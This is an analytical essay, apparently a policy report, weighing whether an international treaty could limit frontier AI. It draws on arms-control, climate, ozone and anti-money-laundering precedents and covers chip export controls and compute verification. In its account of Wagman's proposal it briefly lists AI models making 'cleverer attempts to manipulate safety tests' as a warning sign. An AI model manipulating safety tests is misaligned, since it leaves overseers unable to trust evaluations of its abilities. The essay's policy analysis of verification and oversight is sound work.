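President Putin had offered in September 2025 to observe New START's limits for another year. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that the offer did not include verification. Trump called it a good idea but never formally replied, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026). Six days after the treaty ended, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. American officials made no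 such promise and said the United States had more weapons it could deploy.

Trump wanted a new agreement that included China, which refused to join disarmament talks while its arsenal was much smaller. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their declaration set no timetable, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they announced no plans for arms-control talks. The United States has also been seeking China's agreement to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026). If China agreed, that would be a promising sign for AI inspections, which would need the same kind of access.

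Russia's stated policy suggests that a limit on weapons can hold, at least for a time, after inspections have stopped and the limit is no longer legally binding. The cost of deploying more weapons may explain this as much as the treaty does. Each side can still count the other's missile silos from satellites, but satellites cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile. Without inspections, a government has to guess the number, and its military planners will usually guess high.

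The same problem would be worse for AI, because satellite images cannot show whether a data centre is being used for a permitted purpose or a forbidden training run. A country can also change what its chips are doing much faster than it can load warheads onto hundreds of missiles. If the United States and China lost access to each other's sites, a promise to keep complying with the training cap would give little reassurance.

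New START also shows that a dispute unrelated to a treaty's limits can end inspections. Russia linked its suspension of the treaty to Western support for Ukraine. A crisis over Taiwan could likewise end inspections under an AI treaty, just when each side was most worried about what the other might be building.

### A ban with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapon. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all joined from the start. Members may not develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but the treaty has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

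Around the time it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union was expanding its biological weapons programme. It created a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which produced some medicines but also worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not disprove this for more than a decade.

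The Biological Weapons Convention had no effective way to expose the Soviet biological weapons programme. The decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist who defected to Britain in 1989. The American and British governments then pressed Soviet leaders privately, and the two sides arranged visits to each other's laboratories. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and ordered it to end.

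Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their facilities in December 1991. The ban had no inspections, so he had no reason to think otherwise. Such suspicion would be a serious danger under an AI treaty, because a government that expects its rival to cheat has a strong reason to cheat first.

Members tried to repair the convention after the Soviet programme became known. They spent more than six years negotiating a system of declarations and visits, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The Bush administration argued that the visits would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American drug companies and defence laboratories. The convention had no permanent support office until 2007, when one opened with three staff.

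The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the biological convention both suffered a major scandal in the early 1990s, but inspections improved only under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, after the scandal over Iraq. That treaty had an agency that could propose reforms and start using them, and most of the new burden would fall on countries without nuclear weapons. The biological convention had no agency, and the new rules would have applied to the United States as much as to anyone else. A treaty that postpones verification may therefore never get it, particularly if a great power would have to admit the inspectors. This is a strong reason to include an inspectorate in the first text of an AI treaty, even if its early methods are poor.

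The convention still achieved something. *Our WMD treaties are working* argues that agreements on weapons of mass destruction, including this one, have curbed their spread and use. That claim is hard to test for biological weapons because nobody can count secret programmes. President Nixon had also renounced them in 1969, before the convention existed. But almost every country now belongs, and none openly claims the right to have such weapons. The ban also gave the British and American governments a legal reason to demand answers after Pasechnik defected. Without it, the Soviet programme would have been legal, since the older Geneva Protocol banned only the use of biological weapons.

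### Where civilian and military work look alike

Biopreparat was hard to expose partly because the equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. The convention bans biological agents in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", so an inspector would have to judge what a laboratory intended to do as well as what it had. Some parts of an AI treaty would face this difficulty more than others.

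| Treaty | What monitors look for | Does the purpose matter? | Closest part of an AI treaty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Nuclear material | Yes, but the material gives clues | A register of AI chips |
| Test ban | Explosions | No, civilian ones are banned too | A cap on training |
| New START | Missiles, bombers and warheads | No, all are weapons | American and Chinese inspectors at each other's sites |
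| Biological Weapons Convention | Nothing, as it has no inspectors | Yes, and the same equipment serves both purposes | A ban on research towards superintelligence |

Nuclear inspectors can look for signs of a weapons program by measuring uranium enrichment, because most power stations use uranium enriched to about 3 to 5 percent, while weapons generally use about 90 percent. AI inspectors would have no comparable test for chips, because the same chips can train a customer-service program, a model that designs medicines or one that plans cyberattacks. A single model may be able to do all three.

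A simple cap on training avoids much of this problem. The test ban covers explosions for mining or digging canals as well as for weapons, so its monitors don't have to determine why someone set one off. A cap could apply to every large training run, whatever the developer hoped to achieve. Exemptions, such as the one for medicine in the MIRI draft, would require monitors to judge purpose again. A developer could describe a general model as a medical one, much as India described its first bomb test as peaceful.

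Research restrictions would be more like the biological convention. A scientist looking for a cheaper way to run existing models might discover a better way to train new ones, and could honestly claim to have intended only the first. Audits would face a similar problem, since a model that can help defend a computer network may also be able to attack one. Inspectors could ask what a laboratory was working on, but they would often have to rely on the laboratory's own account or on a whistleblower like Pasechnik.

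An exemption for military work would probably do the most damage. The Soviet Union hid a weapons programme inside a civilian organisation. Under an AI treaty with a military exemption, a government could do the reverse and move a commercial developer's largest training runs into a defence programme. The Council of Europe's AI convention already excludes national defence, and the American and Chinese armed forces would probably want the same from a frontier treaty. An effective cap would have to cover military data centres too, and each government would have to let the other's inspectors into some of them.

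## Can trade and finance move countries that refuse to join?

A treaty can shift the activity it restricts to countries that have not joined, an effect economists call leakage. For example, if a treaty's members have to make steel more cleanly, their steel becomes more expensive, and mills in other countries win some of their customers. A cap on AI training could also cause leakage if developers trained their models in a non-member state or lost customers to rivals there.

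### Where Kyoto's emissions went

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set emission targets for 37 industrialised countries and the European Union. China and India had no targets, and the United States never ratified it. *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011) examined whether emissions had moved to countries without binding targets. It compared each country's own emissions with its carbon footprint, which counts the carbon dioxide released anywhere in the world to make what the country uses. When a German family buys a Chinese washing machine, the carbon dioxide released in making it counts towards China's own emissions but Germany's footprint.

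Aichele and Felbermayr studied 40 countries responsible for more than 80 percent of the world's emissions, and compared 1997 to 2000 with 2004 to 2007. Governments that accepted Kyoto targets might have been cutting emissions anyway. To account for this selection effect, they used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would accept a target. Many of the same governments did both, but joining the court should not itself affect a country's emissions.

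The journal version, *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations* (2012), estimates that a Kyoto target reduced a country's domestic emissions by about 7 percent but did not reduce its carbon footprint. The ratio of imported to domestic emissions rose by about 14 percentage points, and the study concludes that Kyoto had "at best no effect on world-wide emissions".

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Most of the countries that joined both Kyoto and the court are European, and China entered the World Trade Organization just before most of them ratified Kyoto, so cheap Chinese goods might have displaced European factories even without any climate policy. The two economists' estimates also vary. In an earlier article for VoxEU, they calculated that extra carbon imports cancelled about 40 percent of the domestic savings, or 12 percent using the largest plausible figure for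 those savings. *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011) found that a country with a target imported about 8 percent more carbon from countries without one. The effect was clear in at least five of twelve industries, including metals and paper, but not in textiles. Leakage was probably real, but nobody knows how much of Kyoto's benefit it cancelled.

American refusal also weakened the commitments of the countries that joined. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, writes that Canada and Japan, worried about leakage, insisted on generous credit for their forests before they would ratify. Canada ratified, but its 2005 emissions were still about 30 percent above its target.

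Leakage would be more dangerous under an AI treaty than under a climate treaty. If 40 percent of the emissions that members cut reappear abroad, 60 percent of the cut remains, whereas one superintelligence project in a non-member state could cancel the entire benefit of what the members gave up. However, a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of scarce chips, so if members controlled the chips, they could make moving a training run abroad much harder than moving an order for steel.

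### Ten states and a trade restriction

The economist Barrett argues that a climate treaty has to attract members, make them comply and require large emissions cuts, all at once. His work on participation helps explain how trade could bring in reluctant states, as a simplified example with ten identical states can illustrate.

Each of the ten states gives up 3.5 to comply, and its compliance gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. If all ten comply, each receives 10 and gives up 3.5, leaving it 6.5 better off than with no treaty. But a state deciding alone would give up 3.5 for an extra benefit of 1. Joining would leave it 2.5 worse off than if it stayed out, however many others have joined, so no state joins.

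Now suppose that members restrict trade with outsiders, and that each member's restrictions cost each outsider 0.5.

| States already in the treaty | What an outsider loses in trade | What it gains or loses by joining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | −2.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | +0.5 |
| 9 | 4.5 | +2 |

A state gains by joining once the treaty has more than five members, and each new member then adds to the pressure on those still outside. Below that threshold, members leave and the treaty collapses. For example, one of three members could leave, save 2.5 and lose only 1 in trade with the other two.

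A treaty can get states past the tipping point together by requiring a minimum number of ratifications before it takes effect. If it binds nobody until seven states have ratified, an early ratifier risks nothing. Once the treaty is in effect, a member that left would face restrictions from the six others and lose 3, more than the 2.5 it would save by leaving. With a minimum of three, the treaty would take effect and then fall apart, because a member that left would face restrictions from only two others.

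Trade restrictions usually also hurt the countries that impose them. Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) set out a later version of Barrett's model in which members also lose by not trading with outsiders. If each member loses the same 0.5 per outsider, a state gains by joining only once more than seven others are members, so the minimum membership should be nine.

Requiring a minimum number of countries to ratify a treaty before it takes effect does little without a penalty for those that stay out. The Kyoto Protocol had such a requirement, and Barrett finds that it hardly changed anyone's behaviour. The European Union has also offered deeper emissions cuts if other rich countries would match them. Those countries rejected such offers in the 1990s, and Barrett saw little reason to expect them to accept a new one in 2007.

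A credible threat can work without anyone carrying it out. When the United States broke trade rules by taxing imported steel in 2002, the EU prepared tariffs on products such as oranges from Florida, a state that could decide the next presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. The threat was credible because trade rules allowed the EU to retaliate and European producers wanted it to.

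Real states differ, and this matters more for AI than for most subjects. Seven ratifications out of ten would mean little if the other three states included the United States and China. An AI treaty would need a minimum membership for entry into force that named the major parties or required members to hold a large share of the world's computing power. Any two ratifications would bring Miotti's 2023 draft into force, so it could start far below the tipping point.

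### The ozone treaty

The ozone treaty is the best real example of this approach. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. Scientists still disagreed about the size of the danger in March 1985, when governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed them to do research and share information but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

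Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, while research aircraft were still collecting the evidence that would show CFCs had caused the Antarctic ozone loss. *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* counts 24 countries in the original agreement. Industrialised countries promised to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and poorer countries had ten more years to meet the limits.

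The protocol's trade rules worked much like those in Barrett's example. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the protocol taking effect. Later, they also had to stop exporting CFCs to non-members and importing products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from them. A non-member could avoid these restrictions by showing that it kept to the protocol's limits. The protocol could take effect only after at least 11 states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption had ratified it.

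As membership grew, non-member countries had fewer places to sell. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes a tipping point after which countries had almost no choice but to join. The rules also discouraged leakage, because a company that moved its CFC factory to a non-member country would lose its customers in member countries.

Poorer countries also wanted money. India, which had planned to expand its use of CFCs, at first refused to join, and so did China. In 1990 the members created a fund to pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. They set aside $160 million for the first three years and promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

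The Montreal Protocol's original limits were too weak to save the ozone layer, but members could tighten them through a procedure called adjustment, without waiting for another ratification. If members cannot agree unanimously, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes most of the richer members and most of the poorer ones. The change binds every member after six months. Members used adjustments in 1990 to turn the 50 percent cut into a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 to bring the date forward to 1996. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

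The Montreal Protocol had 170 parties by the end of the twentieth century (DeSombre 2000, *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*), and every member of the United Nations has now joined.

The treaty later survived serious cheating. In 2018 scientists led by Stephen Montzka reported that global emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although its production had been banned in every country since 2010. Investigators from a campaign group then found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using it. In 2019 another team used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government raided factories, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level.

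China was already a member, so other governments could ask it to enforce a promise it had made. It also had little reason to protect a few foam companies, but would have much more reason to protect a secret AI project. The detection method would not work for AI, because a training run releases nothing comparable to CFC-11, which anyone with the right instruments can measure in the air outside China.

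### Did cheap substitutes do the work?

*On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* gives the ozone treaty less credit for its success, because the problem was easy to explain, scientists agreed on the cause, and industry had reasonable substitutes for CFCs. It adds that for most countries the expected benefits exceeded the costs, and that some influential ones would have gained by acting alone. A country in that position would have no reason to free-ride. In the ten-state example, it would pay less than 1 to comply and would join without any threat.

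This explains the American position well. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, nine years before the protocol, and expected fewer skin cancers from further cuts. The explanation fits India less well, because India was planning to use more CFCs until the treaty changed the costs.

The treaty also helped create the substitutes. In 1987, companies had no good replacement for CFCs in many uses, and little reason to invest in one while CFCs remained cheap and legal. Inside Climate News notes that the protocol gave chemical companies a guaranteed, growing market for replacements. Those replacements then made tighter limits easier to accept. A government that expected this could sensibly sign before the substitutes were ready.

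The trade rules probably mattered most for countries that exported refrigerators and electronics, while China and India did not join until members offered money. Nearly every country joined, so members hardly ever had to use the restrictions. The threat of restrictions may have worked, or most countries may have wanted to join anyway.

A later amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate, raises the same question. The Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures* credits the amendment's trade rules with making ratification attractive to every country, and notes that the amendment won support from both parties in the US Senate. But those rules do not start until 2033, and American companies already made many of the chemicals that replace hydrofluorocarbons, so they had good reason to want the amendment even without the threat of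 trade restrictions.

Smaller or specialised models can partly substitute for the most capable AI. A hospital that wants help reading scans does not need superintelligence, and a treaty that allowed these models could give companies a market for them. But a government that wants a decisive military advantage would have no comparable substitute.

### A blacklist without a treaty

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has influenced the laws of countries that never joined it, even though it has no founding treaty. The G7 governments created it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it later took on terrorist financing. It has about 40 members. Its officials write standards, review how well countries follow them, and publish the names of those that fall short.

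A country on the "grey list" has agreed to a plan for fixing its weaknesses, and FATF does not ask anyone to punish it. For countries on the "blacklist", such as Iran and North Korea, FATF asks governments to require much stricter checks on transactions and sometimes to limit financial dealings. Banks often react to both lists, and may examine payments from a listed country more closely, charge more to handle them or stop doing business there.

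Pakistan, which is not a member, spent more than four years on the grey list and had to complete 34 tasks before it came off in October 2022. Its parliament passed more than a dozen laws in 2020 alone, and a court jailed Hafiz Saeed, the founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, for financing terrorism.

The political scientist Julia Morse tested whether this was typical and found, in work published in 2019, that countries on FATF's public list were quicker to pass laws against terrorist financing that met its standard. The effect was stronger in countries more closely connected to international markets, as one would expect if governments were reacting to banks and investors. In a 2021 IMF working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold studied 89 developing and emerging economies and estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. The weaknesses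 that put a country on the list might also deter investors by themselves. Kida and Paetzold tried to adjust for this, but it could still account for part of the decline.

Countries find it easier to pass laws against financial crime than to stop it. The IMF's *Fighting Tech-Fueled Crime* (2025) reports delays in implementing FATF's "travel rule", which requires financial firms to pass on the names of the people sending and receiving money. Coda Story is much harsher. It calls FATF's structure and techniques flawed, "perhaps irreparably", and mocks the system for threatening to blacklist Papua New Guinea as though that country were the real problem.

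FATF has had less success with the strongest countries. A threat to limit access to dollars puts little pressure on the United States, which issues them. FATF's 2016 review gave the United States the lowest possible mark for identifying the owners of companies, but FATF did not put the country on a list. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required companies to report their owners, but the Treasury exempted American companies from it in 2025.

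FATF weakens the claim that international standards need a treaty, because officials can set up such a body quickly and revise its standards without waiting for parliaments. But FATF has not replaced treaties, since its standards include joining several of them, such as the 1999 convention against terrorist financing. It also depends on governments to pass laws and on private banks to be wary of risky customers, and an AI version would need someone to fill the banks' role.

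### Wagman's pact without trust

Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority who also chaired FATF's risk group, wants to adapt FATF's methods to AI. Wagman (2026), in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, argues that nuclear arms control is the wrong model because private companies build advanced AI on commercial equipment. Governments would start with a few shared norms and turn them into tests of outcomes, since rules about technical methods would soon be out of date. Independent panels would assess both companies and states. Those that passed would gain trust and access to markets, and those that failed would face rising costs. Wagman considers a US-China understanding essential but thinks only a broader group such as the G20 could keep up the pressure.

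A second article, *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026), appeared in September, three days after Amodei called for slower development. It proposes that the two countries agree on warning signs instead of a permanent speed limit. The signs could include AI doing much more AI research by itself, cleverer attempts to manipulate safety tests, and unusual increases in computing use. If a dangerous ability were approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified work would slow or pause before anyone reached it. The countries would only need to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly", without having to agree about censorship, privacy or military AI.

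This is more realistic than a plan that depends on good relations. The US and Chinese governments both have reason to fear a system that neither can control, even if they agree on little else. They could also agree on warning signs before a full treaty, perhaps through the dialogue they announced later that month.

The pact would still need someone to decide when a dangerous ability is approaching too fast, and the United States and China may disagree most when the stakes are highest. If the rule required both to agree, either could keep going by refusing. A fixed threshold, such as a given increase in computing use, would be harder to dispute but easier to avoid.

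The comparison with finance is also weakest for the United States and China. FATF persuades smaller countries because banks don't need their business. If a panel reported that an American or Chinese laboratory had ignored a warning sign, the penalty would have to come mainly from the other country's government, which might prefer to speed up its own work. Wagman's system could work well against a third country that wanted access to American chips and markets. Between the United States and China, it would depend on each expecting the other to detect a violation quickly and respond in kind.

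### Who could withhold the chips

Access to chips is the closest equivalent in AI to access to dollars. The supply chain depends on TSMC's factories in Taiwan, ASML's machines from the Netherlands, and Nvidia in California, which designs the most important chips. It also depends on high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory chips that feed data to the processor. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make nearly all of this memory. Only a few governments would need to cooperate to withhold the chips, memory and machines.

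The shortage of chips makes a threat to withhold them more believable. The American think tank CNAS (2026) describes chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of computing power. If Nvidia cannot sell to one country, it can sell the same chips to another buyer. Members would therefore lose less by withholding chips than in the version of Barrett's model where trade restrictions hurt both sides equally. This advantage would shrink if supply caught up with demand, or if the treaty reduced demand among members.

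The MIRI draft would already deny AI hardware to non-members. To do this, members would have to license exports of finished chips, memory and chipmaking machines, and refuse a licence unless the buyer's country had joined or accepted equivalent inspections. They would also have to control resale, or a non-member could buy through a middleman. The United States already claims authority over some chips made abroad with American technology, so its rules can apply to a sale between two other countries.

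Members would have to control rented computing power too. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* found no caps on how much a customer could rent remotely, even on advanced chips. The US government tightened its rules on Chinese customers in November 2026, but a treaty would need similar checks in every member state. Otherwise, a company from a non-member country could train a model on chips that never leave a member's territory.

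Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) combine this kind of denial with a FATF-style assessment. They propose an international organisation that would certify countries, not individual companies, as meeting standards for civilian AI. Members could refuse to export specialised hardware to uncertified countries, and refuse to import goods from them that contain or depend on AI.

The export side of this plan is more practical than the import side because customs officers can identify an AI chip but cannot tell whether a foreign engineer designed a car part with a forbidden model. Members of the ozone treaty faced a similar problem when they considered banning imports of goods made with CFCs, such as circuit boards cleaned with them. They decided a ban was impractical because the finished goods contained no CFCs. Barrett makes the same point about taxing imports by the carbon released in making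 them.

Some suppliers are already organising. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that nine governments agreed in November to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China. Such a group could later enforce a treaty, but its present purpose might make China less willing to join one. Thorbecke's *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026) reports that a social media account linked to Chinese state television had warned that safety talks could be another attempt to hold back China's technology. Countries could end the ozone restrictions against them by keeping the limits. Chip controls would need to offer a similarly clear way to end them if China were to see them as part of a safety agreement.

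### What China can make for itself

Huawei is China's main alternative to Nvidia, but it is far behind. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much less powerful. To compare total output, Epoch AI counts how many of Nvidia's older H100 chips would provide the same computing power. Huawei's production comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts the gap at roughly 25 times.

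Even that small share depends partly on foreign parts. A teardown of Huawei's leading 2025 chip found processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korean companies. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the rest of its stockpile in 2026. With only Chinese memory, its output could stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much memory as China made for it in 2028, its output would still reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Controls on chipmaking machines will probably keep Huawei's chips three to four years behind until at least 2030.

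CFR, another American think tank, goes too far in claiming that a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would still leave it below half of Nvidia's. On Epoch AI's figures, a 26-fold increase would match everything Nvidia makes in 2026. More usefully, CFR warns against exports, calculating that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028. If the United States sells China that computing power, it can no longer use its advantage in a negotiation.

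For now, other countries cannot turn to Huawei for AI chips instead. The company has put its overseas plans on hold, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). A middle-sized country that refused an AI treaty would therefore struggle to build a large new data centre without chips from the members. If China had also joined, the refusing country would have almost no other supplier.

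China itself is in a much stronger position than the production figures suggest. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the computing power of a large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The paper used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the site's power supply, and Huawei's sales to estimate the chips inside. The site has only about 7 percent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

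But 81,000 H100-equivalents is far above the limits in some treaty proposals. The Horinger site could perform the 10²⁴ operations allowed by the MIRI cap in about three and a half hours, compared with two years for 16 H100s. It could reach 10²⁶, the threshold in California's law, in about two weeks. Real training would be slower, because chips in a large cluster spend time waiting for one another, but the site could still exceed the MIRI cap easily if training took several times as long. Withholding new chips could therefore keep China from matching the largest American training runs, but not from exceeding the cap.

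Better training methods would also reduce the advantage. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a site with a fourteenth of Colossus 2's computing power could match what Colossus 2 can train today in about two and a half years, without any new chips. American developers would improve too, so China might stay behind, but members of a treaty meant to prevent superintelligence would have to worry about absolute ability as well as who is ahead.

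Chip denial would therefore give China a reason to join, but it would not make China's membership unnecessary. Its value would depend on what members asked for in return for chips. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues that economic leverage works only when the target needs the product more than the seller does, cannot buy it elsewhere and can tolerate the concession. It also argues that no amount of economic pain will make a state give up an interest it considers existential. China might share incident reports or accept some inspections in exchange for chips, but it would be much less likely to give up developing superintelligence if it expected the United States to continue.

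If the United States stayed out, the same embargo would be almost useless. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the country had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, and an embargo would leave those clusters running. Members would also need Taiwan to stop supplying the United States, which it relies on for weapons, and the Netherlands to withhold ASML machines whose light sources come from a factory in San Diego.

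## Could an incomplete AI treaty make matters worse?

A treaty with too few members or too little leverage might fail. Some critics fear it would make matters worse by reassuring people who ought to stay worried, holding back only the countries that obey it, or giving too much power to whoever runs it. Better drafting could answer some of these objections, but others apply to any AI treaty.

### False assurance

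In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty removed most of the fallout that had frightened the public. The historian Paul Boyer described how American protest against nuclear weapons faded after 1963, partly because the treaty made the danger seem smaller. Testing moved underground, where the treaty allowed it, and the United States carried out most of its roughly 1,000 tests after signing. Governments did not agree on a full ban until 1996.

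An AI treaty could have the same effect if it required only incident reports and a few standard tests, but voters concluded that governments had dealt with superintelligence. The channel that the United States and China announced in September already carries some of this risk. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, describes it as "thinner than the label suggests". By several accounts, it is for now just an open line between Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, with no standing technical staff.

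People who want a ban on superintelligence have the most reason to worry about false assurance. An essay in Persuasion argues that testing models before release and controlling exports "fall far short", because companies are trying to build something much more dangerous than a cyberweapon. On this view, a treaty aimed at anything less than superintelligence misses the main danger. Such a treaty would not stop anyone from building superintelligence, but it could still produce a register of chips, which a ban would need, or an agreed way to test models.

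A weak treaty does harm only if it displaces something stronger, and as of December 2026 no stronger international agreement exists. National and state laws are at greater risk, because Congress could override stricter state rules in the act implementing a treaty. The ozone treaty avoids part of this problem by expressly allowing its members to adopt stricter measures. An AI treaty could also let countries adopt stricter measures, but Congress would still decide how much freedom to leave American states.

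Supporters of a modest first treaty reply that governments can tighten it later. Governments did tighten the ozone treaty and nuclear inspections, but the 1963 test ban and the Biological Weapons Convention stayed much as they were. Procedure explains some of the difference. The ozone treaty had a voting rule and the IAEA had a board that could act, while any change to the 1963 treaty needed American, Soviet and British consent. In 1991 many members wanted to turn that treaty into a full ban, but the United States and Britain opposed it.

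The burden that stricter rules place on countries matters at least as much. The ozone limits became easier to accept as substitutes improved, and stricter nuclear inspections fell mostly on countries without nuclear weapons. A stricter AI treaty would mainly restrict the United States and China. Drafters can include a voting rule and an inspectorate from the start, but they cannot make stricter limits easy for those two countries to accept. A weak AI treaty would therefore probably stay weak unless an accident changed their governments' minds.

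### Would only the honest obey?

In an open society, a company that broke a treaty would have to worry about courts, journalists and its own employees. A government that controls all three can cheat more safely, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. Some opponents of an AI treaty conclude that cautious American developers would stop while authoritarian governments carried on in secret.

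The same sceptics often doubt that international law can prevent any catastrophe when a powerful state has enough to gain from breaking it. They cite the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders as it gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory. Russia annexed Crimea twenty years later. The memorandum is easy to criticise because it had no inspectors or penalties, and its main remedies were consultation and an appeal to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. An AI treaty could have better enforcement, but the sceptics are right that no clause can force a nuclear power to comply. The treaty would therefore need a way to detect cheating early enough for other states to respond.

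*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides detection into three tasks: watching chips in registered data centres, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. It considers the first two feasible, because inspectors can have a data centre's power cut off and the chip supply chain is so narrow. Hidden chips are harder to find. Epoch AI has located sites containing 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large sites and used public sources. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, leaving millions without a clearly identified owner.

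Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Running at full speed, a site of that size could perform the 10²⁴ operations allowed by the MIRI cap in about 28 hours. It would need almost four months to reach 10²⁶, the threshold in California's law. Satellites could therefore help considerably to enforce a cap near California's threshold, but would add little to the enforcement of MIRI's. Searching for hidden data centres should become less important over time if the parties track every new chip, because a hidden stockpile could not then grow.

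Inspections could also expose legitimate secrets. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because civilian and military systems look alike. An inspector who got close enough to tell them apart, they say, would learn too much about both. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that an IAEA for AI would not work.

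A simple cap on training is easier to check than a rule that depends on the training's purpose. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes one way to do it. Inspectors would record a digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre. If they later had doubts, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched those fingerprints. Neither side would need to trust the other's processors.

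Vaynman and Volpe's argument applies more strongly to audits, because auditors have to examine the models themselves. Anthropic showed confidential evidence to METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR still published its main conclusions about risk and disclosed where the redactions mattered. Treaty auditors could work similarly, but Anthropic would be much less willing to show the same evidence to inspectors from China.

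Small experiments are the hardest to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), by a co-author of the MIRI draft, cites a study of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced about half of those innovations using fewer than eight H100s, or around 10²¹ operations. Both figures fall below the MIRI draft's thresholds for registering clusters and approving training runs. Only the draft's ban on research would cover such work, and nobody knows how to find every cluster of that size.

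Larger experiments would still expose some projects, because many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one and so need larger tests. Scher also lists 28 ways to enforce research limits, including rewards and asylum for whistleblowers. Scher informally guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. Even if that is right on average, the remaining research could concentrate in the countries where whistleblowing is most dangerous.

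A well-designed treaty can therefore prevent much of the unequal compliance with a cap on large training runs, but not with limits on small-scale research. That is a serious objection to any treaty that depends on stopping the development of better algorithms.

### What is a lead worth?

In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if only the United States stopped AI development, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A secret Chinese project could then pull ahead. How much the United States would lose depends on what superintelligence can do, but governments will act on what they believe it can do.

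| What a government believes | Value of a lead | Likely response to suspected cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
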